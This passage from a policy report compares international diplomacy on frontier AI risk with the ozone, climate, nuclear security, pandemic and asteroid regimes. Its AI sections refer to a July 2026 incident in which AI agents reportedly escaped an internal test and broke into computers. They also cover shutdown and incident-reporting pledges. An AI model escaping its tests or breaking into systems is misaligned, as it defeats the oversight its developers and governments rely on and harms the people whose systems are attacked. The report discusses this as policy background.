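Security Council members could not agree even on the general direction. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the technology leaders were right and that governments could not ignore them. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Russia's representative accepted that humans must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to choose its own controls. The United States, Russia and China can each veto a resolution,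 so the Council is unlikely to adopt binding rules while they disagree.

### The Trump–Xi arrangement on AI incidents

Ten days before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News reported that Trump preferred this name for AI, and that the two sides would hold a follow-up exchange in November.

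The arrangement is small, but it is the only one of the autumn that commits both leading countries in frontier AI. If AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before anyone treated it as an attack. The arrangement does not require testing or limit what either country may build.

Most of the public information about it comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing did not immediately comment. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a news report on the visit, described the summit as "short on breakthroughs". Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together"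 very difficult.

### The Paris Call and its missing teeth

President Macron brought about 50 leaders, executives and researchers together on 9 November, most of them by video. The first reports differ on who signed. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and omitting the company Sakana AI. Five of the nine states on that list had already signed the Call for Control. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

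Several of the promises closely match what went wrong in July. Developers promised shutdown mechanisms that also have to cover "internal use", and OpenAI's agents had escaped during an internal test. The signatories promised to share information about serious "AI control incidents", and governments promised secure channels for employees who want to report dangers without losing their jobs. Another passage deals with people who remove safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

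CeSIA, the French safety group, objected that the Call is too weak, and the wording largely supports this. The firmest promise is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but it covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so a company in a country without any has promised very little. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They set no shared limits on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise.

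Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had called for enforceable rules in September. He wanted every country to license AI systems before companies build them and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market. His institute has campaigned for such measures for years, so it was one of the groups with proposals ready when the incident happened.

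Macron later moved partway in that direction. In a video message to the Barbados summit, he argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This is so far only Macron's proposal, but if the EU adopted it, Google and Meta would have a strong commercial reason to sign.

### What smaller states asked for in Bridgetown

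The United Nations and Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Guterres proposed a multilateral framework there for managing AI risk, which would cover shared safety measures, testing methods, transparency and independent oversight. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety systems.

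Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But his term ends in December 2026, so someone else will have to do most of the work of persuading governments.

The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. She also thought a company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. A country can demand these things as a customer, without building frontier models itself.

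Such countries are poorly equipped to deal with an incident. Gill cited a World Bank report that found 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Many governments also cannot test models built by foreign companies. Participants proposed that countries in each region share a pool of specialised AI chips, and the summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

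Access had also been the main theme in New Delhi, where it largely replaced catastrophic risk. In Bridgetown, participants asked for access and testing capacity along with support for the international effort to keep frontier models under human control. This suggests that the summits never had to drop catastrophic risk to address poorer countries' priorities.

### Washington and Beijing

The American position hardly changed after the July incident. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. On 25 June 2026, Jacob Helberg of the State Department announced a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects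 global AI governance* (2026). After the incident, Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were not a reason to constrain AI with new global structures.

The American argument is partly about AI's benefits, which Kratsios offered to share with allies, and partly about competition. "Whoever wins with AI wins", Trump told reporters in September. But an escaped agent can harm the country that is winning as easily as any other. The administration seems to accept this to some extent, since it would otherwise have had little reason to set up the channel with China.

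China presented itself as the more cooperative power. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and for developing countries to have a stronger voice, according to 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

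However, China's offer was less demanding than it sounded. Fu defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive groups that make others take sides. He also encouraged open-source models, which are hard to reconcile with the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call because a developer can't shut down a model that people have already downloaded. China signed neither the Paris Call nor the Call for Control.

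Trump and Xi repeated their positions when they met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Trump argued that rules could slow innovation, and Xi wanted people to keep control of AI, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

### Would leaders have returned to the subject anyway?

Top-level diplomatic interest in AI was already growing before July 2026. On 31 December 2025, four members of the Security Council issued a joint statement on AI and international security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The G7 discussed AI at its June 2026 summit in Evian, which the Paris Call's signatories later listed among the efforts that had prepared the way for their own. In July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never joined an international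 discussion on AI before.

The incident cannot have caused any of this. UN members had agreed on the dialogue and the scientific panel in 2025. By 23 July, participants in a policy dialogue had received a Brookings background paper whose title, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), shows how crowded the diplomatic calendar already was. Many leaders would have mentioned AI at the UN in September anyway, so the large number who did is weak evidence of the incident's influence.

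The content of leaders' statements about AI is better evidence. The December statement covered AI in armed conflict and crises, and the Geneva dialogue covered AI governance in general. After July, leaders concentrated on control, testing and incident reporting. The Call for Control mentioned systems that had escaped their tests, and the Paris Call included promises about the kind of internal test that had failed.

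France hosted the 2025 summit that dropped the subject of loss of control, then brought it to the Security Council nineteen months later. Macron was president both times, so a change of host or government cannot explain the reversal. But France also held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the meeting in Evian, so its thinking may have started to change before the break-in.

Rising capability does not explain well why attention returned in 2026, because models had also improved steadily while interest at the summits was fading. It does help explain the incident, since less capable agents could not have organised such an attack. Better models probably affected diplomacy mainly by making an event like this possible.

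The effect of the companies' warnings is harder to separate from that of the incident. Miliband based his argument at the Security Council on the warnings, and Guterres referred to them in Bridgetown. But company heads had given warnings in 2024 and 2025 without changing the summits' course. The difference in September 2026 was that two of them slowed their own work after the break-in. The incident may have made the companies more cautious and their warnings more believable, in which case the warnings are not a separate explanation.

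Timing also mattered. The General Assembly meets every September, and in 2026 France happened to preside over the Security Council that month. If the break-in had happened in October, leaders would have had to wait almost a year for a comparable gathering, and much of the alarm could have faded by then.

The return of attention fits Kingdon's theory, since an alarming event came first and leaders then relied on existing proposals such as model testing. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because it is only one case and so much happened in the same few months that it would have been hard for it not to fit.

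The incident probably changed what leaders said about AI more than how often they said it, and it probably swayed governments that were already sympathetic. It did not sway the government with the most influence over the companies involved. On 24 November, four months after the break-in, Guterres was still asking the Security Council for common rules on frontier AI. Congress needed seventeen months to pass its oil spill law, even though it had drafts to work from and the power to bind the companies. The next summit in the series is in June 2027, eleven months after the break-in.

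## What kept ozone and climate change on the diplomatic calendar

Governments have met every year since 1989 to discuss the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and almost every year since 1995 to discuss climate change, whether or not the public was alarmed. Catastrophic AI risk largely dropped out of the summit series until AI agents escaped their tests in July 2026. Much of the difference is due to the ozone and climate treaties, which set when governments meet and what they have to review.

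### The ozone treaties

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but limited no chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added the first limits, which would halve industrialised countries' use of CFCs by 1999.

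Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, stressed in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments accepted these costs before anyone had proved that CFCs were causing harm. British scientists had reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but its cause was still uncertain, and the negotiators deliberately left the Antarctic loss out of their talks. Benedick helped write the treaty, so he had reason to think well of it, but his account still makes ozone a useful precedent for AI, because governments were also acting on a forecast.

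He also valued the treaty's flexibility. Governments that disagreed about how strict the limits should be could accept modest ones in 1987 because the treaty required them to review the limits later.

### How the Montreal Protocol brings governments back

*The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Ozone Secretariat, 1987) gives governments several reasons to keep meeting. Article 11 requires the parties, the states that have joined, to meet regularly, and Article 12 provides a secretariat to prepare the meetings. The parties met 38 times in the 38 years from 1989 to 2026.

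Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol legally requires the parties to review their limits on ozone-depleting substances at least every four years, using the findings of expert panels, which cannot change the limits themselves. No summit host had a similar duty to consider the International AI Safety Report.

Reviews of the Montreal Protocol achieve more because the parties can act on them without negotiating a new treaty each time. Article 2 lets the parties tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The change then binds all of them, normally six months after formal notice. In 1990 governments agreed to end rich countries' production of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

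Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, as LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains.

Governments also return to negotiate over money. Developing countries had little reason to give up cheap refrigerants to limit damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes. Donors refill the fund every three years, so they and the recipients regularly have something to negotiate.

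Article 4 penalizes countries that stay outside the treaty by barring parties from importing the controlled chemicals from them. The *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) extended this ban to another chemical. Each new member reduced the market open to the countries that remained outside. Every country eventually joined, which is rare for any treaty, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The fund also encouraged countries to join, so the trade ban does not fully explain why they all did.

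### A new task at Kigali

By 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had dealt with most of the chemicals that had worried them in 1987. They took on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) rather than let the meetings wind down. Industry had adopted HFCs as replacements for the earlier chemicals. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. That year's Kigali Amendment commits its parties to reducing them in steps. The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that this would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

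This was also a kind of agenda drift, since a treaty about ozone now deals largely with climate. But the parties formally decided to add HFCs, and they kept the old controls in force.

The parties returned to Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they adopted 22 decisions and agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money. Funding talks ran into the early hours of Saturday. Most of the other business was technical, such as approving a method for destroying old chemicals and shortening a preparatory meeting from five days to four.

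Few people outside the field would find these meetings exciting, but officials attend because their governments have obligations to discuss. The meetings can therefore continue without the excitement that Downs thought a problem needed to hold attention. They also don't require presidents or prime ministers to attend, unlike the leader-level summits on nuclear security.

Scientists prepare for the meetings on their own timetable. For the 2026 assessment, NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, set dates for two rounds of drafts, outside review, a July meeting in Geneva and delivery of the full text on 31 December. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) also covers how deliberately putting reflective particles into the atmosphere would affect ozone. A scheduled assessment can therefore alert governments to a new danger before anything has gone wrong.

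### The climate calendar

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. Its parties must meet every year unless they decide otherwise. They first met in Berlin in 1995 and have missed only 2020, when the pandemic forced a postponement. Their 31st conference, COP31, was in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. A permanent secretariat in Bonn prepares the conferences and collects national reports.

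The WMO and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, before the convention existed, and it published six full assessments between 1990 and 2023. Researchers write the reports, but governments approve the summaries line by line. This process is slow and gives governments more influence over the wording than they have over the International AI Safety Report. But a government that has approved a finding will struggle to dismiss it at the next conference.

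The Paris Agreement of 2015 added a requirement that each country submit a new pledge every five years. Each pledge should go further than the country's last one, and governments review their combined progress two years before the pledges are due. Countries set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

The latest climate pledges were due in 2025, and many came late. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted one, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from Antalya. A fixed date lets officials and campaigners see which governments are late, though it evidently doesn't make them submit on time.

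A less well-known rule, Rule 16 of the convention's draft rules of procedure, puts any item that a conference has not finished "automatically" onto the agenda of the next one, unless the parties decide otherwise. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that the Antalya conference applied the rule to three items, including the programme for cutting emissions faster.

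Rule 16 limits what a host can do. Turkey made electrification its theme, and around 80 countries signed up to a target for 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). But Turkey could not replace the formal agenda with that theme, as France and India were free to do at the AI summits. The weakness of Rule 16 is that governments can carry an item forward for years without settling it. One such item is the rules of procedure themselves, which are still a draft because the parties have never agreed how to vote. Most decisions therefore require consensus.

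### After Copenhagen

Newspaper coverage of climate change was much less regular than the conferences. The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder has tracked it since 2004. In its data, coverage rose steeply to a peak in December 2009, when leaders met in Copenhagen, then fell sharply in 2010 and stayed lower for several years.

Copenhagen was a disappointment. More than a hundred leaders attended, but the conference only took note of a short political accord that a few of them had drafted. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window had closed, because people had seen leaders try and fail and many governments were preoccupied with the financial crisis.

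Yet the next two meetings went ahead without any new alarm to prompt them. In Cancún in 2010, negotiators formally adopted much of what they had only noted in Copenhagen. In Durban in 2011, with media coverage still low, they set a 2015 deadline for negotiating what became the Paris Agreement.

This is good evidence that a calendar can keep negotiations going after news coverage fades, but weaker evidence that the calendar caused the later success. The United States and China reached an understanding on emissions in 2014 and renewable energy was getting cheaper, so leaders might have returned to the subject anyway. Without the calendar, though, they would have had to create a forum first, and the calendar also kept experienced negotiators in place.

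### The American withdrawal as a test

The Trump administration announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the climate convention. Stiell (2026), the head of the convention's secretariat, replied in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* that all other nations were "stepping forward together". The United Nations (2026) received formal notice on 27 February, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. The United States had already left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, the date given in a United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2025).

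The United States was therefore still a party to the convention when COP31 opened in November, but it sent no official delegation. It had also stayed away from COP30 in Brazil, according to Scientific American. The two conferences are a fair test of whether a treaty can keep governments' attention when a major power is absent.

Attendance at the climate talks held up without the United States. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reported that 197 nations would be represented in Antalya, so other countries had not followed the United States in staying away. *UN's COP31 Climate Conference Fizzles Out as Global Policy Divides Deepen* (Berwyn, 2026) put the number of participants at more than 100,000. The participant count is weaker evidence about governments, because many people who attend conferences of this size do not negotiate.

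*Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that members of Congress and governors, who had no official mandate, filled venues across the conference after the Democrats' midterm victories and promised that the United States would return. They could make that promise partly because the international climate process still existed.

The results were poor. The conference ran two days late, making it the longest in the series, and governments failed to agree on its main political statement, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Chatterjee and Kung put most of the blame on the EU, and say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its faults. They write for the Third World Network,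 an advocacy group that has long criticised rich countries' positions.

Neither account attributes the collapse to the absence of the United States, and governments had argued about fossil fuels at earlier conferences that it attended. Its absence may have mattered more for funding. Carbon Brief found that climate finance pledges had fallen by 70% as the conference met, and the United States had stopped funding poorer countries' efforts to cope with climate change.

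The treaty process continued after the pact failed. Governments adopted decisions, most of them modest, on many items that earlier conferences had scheduled. COP32 is due in Ethiopia from 8 to 19 November 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), and its agenda will include the items carried over under Rule 16.

So far, the convention has held governments' attention without the United States. That period has been short, however, and many governments probably expect the country to return after the 2028 election. They might invest less in the process if they thought the United States had left for good.

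### Attention and results

The two treaties have kept their subjects before governments for more than thirty years, with very different results. The parties to the ozone treaty have phased out 99.5% of the damaging substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. These gases stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the ozone layer will take much longer to recover. According to WMO's summary of the 2022 assessment, it should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies remain in place.

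The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be a misleading guide to the long-term trend. The WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole over Antarctica as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The next year's hole was the seventh largest by average area in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026). NOAA scientists attributed its size to unusual winds around Antarctica, and estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

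The work of restoring the ozone layer is also unfinished. Manufacturers are still allowed to use some controlled substances to make other chemicals, on the assumption that little escapes. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026), a paper in Nature Communications, estimates that leakage is typically 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in its reference case. If leakage continued at the higher rate, it could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

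Emissions, the basic measure of progress on climate change, have risen during three decades of conferences. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by about 60%, from roughly 23.5 billion tonnes in 1995, the year of the first conference, to about 38 billion in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers.

Projections of warming are more favourable. According to the Antalya draft, some projections made before the Paris Agreement exceeded 4°C, while full implementation of current national plans would lead to about 2.6°C. But diplomats wrote the draft to show that the agreement is working, and cheaper clean energy explains part of the change. Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) also reports that the UN Environment Programme's projection rose by 0.1°C in 2026, which the programme attributed to the American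 withdrawal.

An issue can therefore have a permanent place on the agenda even as efforts to address it fail. Regular meetings can even hide that failure, because a government can attend every year and cite its attendance as action. The ozone treaty paid countries to comply with binding limits, which governments could tighten. The climate convention has regular meetings and scientific assessments, but its obligations are much weaker.

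### Where frontier AI differs

| | Ozone | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main indicators | Ozone and the gases that destroy it | Temperature and greenhouse gases | Test results and known incidents |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals for most uses | Cleaner energy for many uses | No general replacement |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Fossil fuel producers and users in every country | A small number of AI companies |
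| Pace of change | Decades | Decades | Months |

Independent measurement may be the hardest advantage to reproduce for AI. At Kigali in 2026, governments discussed a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the amount of the gas that scientists detect in the air, and agreed to ask for more analysis. A country that under-reports its emissions can still be caught, because the gas mixes into an atmosphere that others can sample. AI has no equivalent, because testers see only the models a company shows them.

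Monitoring also has to be maintained, and governments can neglect it even under the most successful environmental treaty. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. The parties discussed new monitoring stations at Kigali but could not agree on how to run them.

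The availability of substitutes only partly explains the Montreal Protocol's success, though people often give it as the reason. In 1987 industry had alternatives for spray cans but not for many other uses, and Benedick thought the limits themselves gave companies a reason to develop the rest. Limits on frontier AI might similarly encourage safer designs. But refrigerator buyers don't care which gas is inside, whereas customers pay for an AI model's abilities, and those same abilities are part of what makes it dangerous.

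Like CFCs, frontier AI has only a handful of producers, and a government can negotiate with them more easily than climate negotiators can with everyone who burns fuel. However, CFCs were a small part of the business of DuPont, their largest producer, and it could expect to sell the replacements. Frontier models are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic. Frontier AI companies are also concentrated in the United States and China, so one country's withdrawal could damage an AI treaty far more than withdrawals have damaged the climate convention.

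The strongest reason not to copy the ozone timetable is how fast AI changes. A four-year interval that began at Bletchley Park would end several months after the Geneva summit of June 2027, and the models under review would be long out of date. Yearly meetings would help more, but models can change a great deal in a year, so governments would also need a way to make decisions between meetings. This could perhaps be a standing committee with the power to adjust safety requirements within weeks. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have a similar power to adjust limits on chemicals they already control.

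## What lasted and what lapsed in nuclear security, pandemic and asteroid diplomacy

The Nuclear Security Summits stopped after four meetings between 2010 and 2016, and no treaty required governments to continue them. They resemble the AI summits more closely than ozone or climate diplomacy does, because leaders attended in person, adopted only voluntary texts, and were trying to prevent a catastrophe that had never happened, a nuclear explosion set off by terrorists. Pandemics and asteroids have stayed on the diplomatic calendar by other means. Governments also still review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years or so, although the last three reviews ended without agreement.

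### Obama's four summits

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama called nuclear terrorism the most immediate and extreme threat to global security. He set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and promised a summit on the subject. A terrorist group would find it extremely hard to make the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, so guarding existing stocks blocks its most likely route to building one.

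Forty-seven countries took part in the first Nuclear Security Summit, in Washington in April 2010. South Korea hosted the second in 2012, the Netherlands the third in 2014, and Obama the last in Washington in 2016. Obama and Rishi Sunak both championed a specialist concern, but Obama stayed in office for all four nuclear summits, while Sunak lost power before the third AI summit.

The subject of the nuclear security summits changed much less between hosts than that of the AI summits. South Korea added radioactive sources, which terrorists could use in a "dirty bomb". It also added the overlap between nuclear safety and security, a natural topic a year after the Fukushima nuclear accident. But materials for nuclear bombs remained the main subject, and American officials helped prepare every meeting.

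### House gifts and gift baskets

Each nuclear security summit's communiqué needed every country's consent, so the more demanding promises went into separate pledges. Diplomats called a country's own pledge a "house gift". Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left the country in March 2012, days before the second summit. Leaders knew they would soon meet the same colleagues again, which gave them a reason to fulfil their pledges on time.

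Groups of willing countries made joint pledges called "gift baskets", some much more demanding than others. In 2014, 35 countries promised to follow international guidance on nuclear security and to let foreign experts review their arrangements. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Promoting Full and Universal Implementation of UNSCR 1540 (2004)* (2016), a group of states promised mainly to "advocate" for a UN committee to cooperate more with other organisations.

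The White House said that more than 3.8 tonnes of uranium and plutonium, enough for about 150 bombs, were removed or disposed of under Obama, from over 50 sites in 30 countries. American programmes to collect such material were already running before 2009, so the summits deserve only part of the credit. The amount is small compared with the hundreds of tons that remain in 22 countries, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Much of the remainder is military material, which the summits barely addressed.

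An international convention on protecting nuclear material originally covered mostly material in transit between countries. In 2005 its members agreed to extend it to domestic use and storage and to sabotage, but the amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of them. The number of countries adhering to the amendment more than tripled during the summit years, The Foreign Service Journal reports, and it took effect in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and advises governments on guarding them, also received more money for nuclear security.

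### Russia's absence and the handover

Russia attended the first three summits but not the fourth. President Putin complained that the organisers had invited Russia to help draft only one of five action plans, according to Arms Control Today's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*. The complaint had some substance, but a larger role in the drafting might not have been enough to persuade Russia to attend. It had announced in late 2014 that it would stay away, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with the West. Russia and the United States together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material.

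Obama's term was nearly over, and officials had not planned a permanent series. The communiqué of the Nuclear Security Summit (2016) announced "the end of the Nuclear Security Summit process in this format". Participants promised to support the work through five existing bodies:

- the United Nations
- the IAEA
- INTERPOL, the international police organisation
- the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia had founded in 2006
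- the Global Partnership, a group of donor countries that pays for work against weapons of mass destruction

The action plans were voluntary, and parts of them contained little that was new. The IAEA plan, as archived by the American Presidency Project, called on governments to advocate for the agency "to continue its leading role" and to keep organising meetings with the other bodies. Leaders also wanted to maintain their network of officials, and about forty countries later formed a contact group to do so.

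Some specialists doubted at the time that this would be enough. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) describes four years of talks in which officials from 29 countries and experts from industry and elsewhere agreed that the existing "patchwork" of voluntary measures and institutions was inadequate to the threat.

### Nuclear security without the leaders

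The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, publishes an index that scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material and facilities. Scores improved substantially from 2012 to 2018, but improvement had slowed markedly by the 2020 edition. Samantha Neakrase, then at the organisation, took this as a sign that progress had depended on the summits or similar high-level events.

By 2023 some of the gains had reversed. *The 2023 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2023) found that 11 countries with weapons-usable material were doing less than in 2020 to reassure others that the material was secure, for instance by inviting foreign reviewers. Other work continued without the leaders. Civilian stocks of highly enriched uranium were still falling gradually, and more countries were meeting their main legal obligations.

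The latest edition of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's index, the *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), reports that conditions have deteriorated dramatically in Russia and the United States, the largest holders of nuclear material. The American score fell further than any country's ever has between editions, but twelve other countries kept improving their own security and helping others. Forty-seven countries have still not ratified the amended convention, which is due for a review conference in 2027.

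Neakrase's explanation is plausible, but the index can't establish it. Improvement continued for two years after the last summit, perhaps because governments were still carrying out old pledges. Countries may also have done the easy work first. The United States declined in the index in 2026 mainly because its nuclear regulator had become less independent, which another summit might not have prevented. The Nuclear Threat Initiative campaigns for leaders to give nuclear security more attention, so it has reason to stress the harm done by their absence.

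The fate of the five bodies is clearer evidence. The Global Initiative, an informal group led by the United States and Russia, had 89 member countries when it paused after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Romania started a replacement, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026) counts only 63 of the countries it covers as members, and Russia, China and India are not among them. The IAEA, which has its own staff, budget and governing board, kept working despite the war. The Global Initiative was poorly suited to work that had to continue even if its two leaders stopped cooperating.

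### Alarm and neglect in pandemic diplomacy

Pandemics return to leaders' attention because outbreaks keep happening. SARS, a respiratory disease, spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003 and killed almost 800 people. Chinese officials hid its extent for months. At the time, international rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

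Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in 1995 to revise the International Health Regulations but made slow progress. After SARS, they finished within two years. The revised regulations, adopted in 2005, bind almost every country. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and must maintain basic laboratories and disease surveillance.

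The regulations came with no fund to pay for those laboratories and no inspectors to check them. In 2014, after WHO had extended the deadline, only about a third of countries reported that they had the required capacities. WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises had roughly halved. That year Ebola spread through West Africa, where it eventually killed more than 11,000 people. WHO took almost five months from the first official reports to declare an international emergency.

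Governments then created an emergency programme and a contingency fund at WHO. WHO and the World Bank also set up an expert board, which warned in September 2019 that countries panic during outbreaks and neglect preparation afterwards. It also warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill tens of millions of people. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about three months later.

In March 2021 more than twenty leaders called for a pandemic treaty. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2024. Most people had stopped thinking about COVID-19 by the time WHO's members adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without the United States, which was leaving the organisation.

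The pandemic agreement is not yet in force because countries cannot sign it until they have settled an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Poorer countries, which waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines, want firm guarantees before they hand over samples, while countries with large drug industries worry about burdens on research.

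Members missed the annex's original deadline of May 2026. In mid-September, delegations were still discussing which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Some saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. But *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects warned of the dangers of delay.

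Talks in November went better. The Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, more than seven years after COVID-19 began, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, but no country had ratified it by December 2026 because none could yet sign it.

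Between health emergencies, governments neglected funding and preparation more than meetings. Health ministers and officials have met every year at the World Health Assembly, which gave governments somewhere to negotiate as soon as they were alarmed but did not make them pay for laboratories in quiet years. Each emergency left something governments could build on the next time, such as new rules, an emergency programme or a draft treaty.

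### Chelyabinsk and a proposal already in Vienna

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 19 metres wide exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,200 people, according to the space journalist Leonard David. A UN subcommittee on space was meeting in Vienna that week, and asteroids were already on its agenda.

Specialists had prepared for years before the explosion. The UN held a conference on the danger in 1995, and in 2001 its committee on outer space created Action Team 14 to find gaps in existing work. The team's final report, the United Nations' *Near-Earth objects, 2012-2013* (2012), is dated 17 December 2012, two months before the explosion. Slides from UNOOSA (2013), the UN's space office, show the proposals on 18 February, three days after the explosion. The proposals called for an International Asteroid Warning Network to find and track dangerous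 objects, and a Space Mission Planning Advisory Group in which space agencies would plan how to deflect one.

This work began before the Chelyabinsk explosion, though popular accounts sometimes credit the explosion with starting it. The explosion probably made approval easier, as the theory of focusing events would predict when a proposal is ready. The General Assembly welcomed the recommendations in December 2013, and both groups held their first meetings within about two months. The UN Information Service (2015) reported that the subcommittee dissolved Action Team 14 in February 2015 because the team had finished its job.

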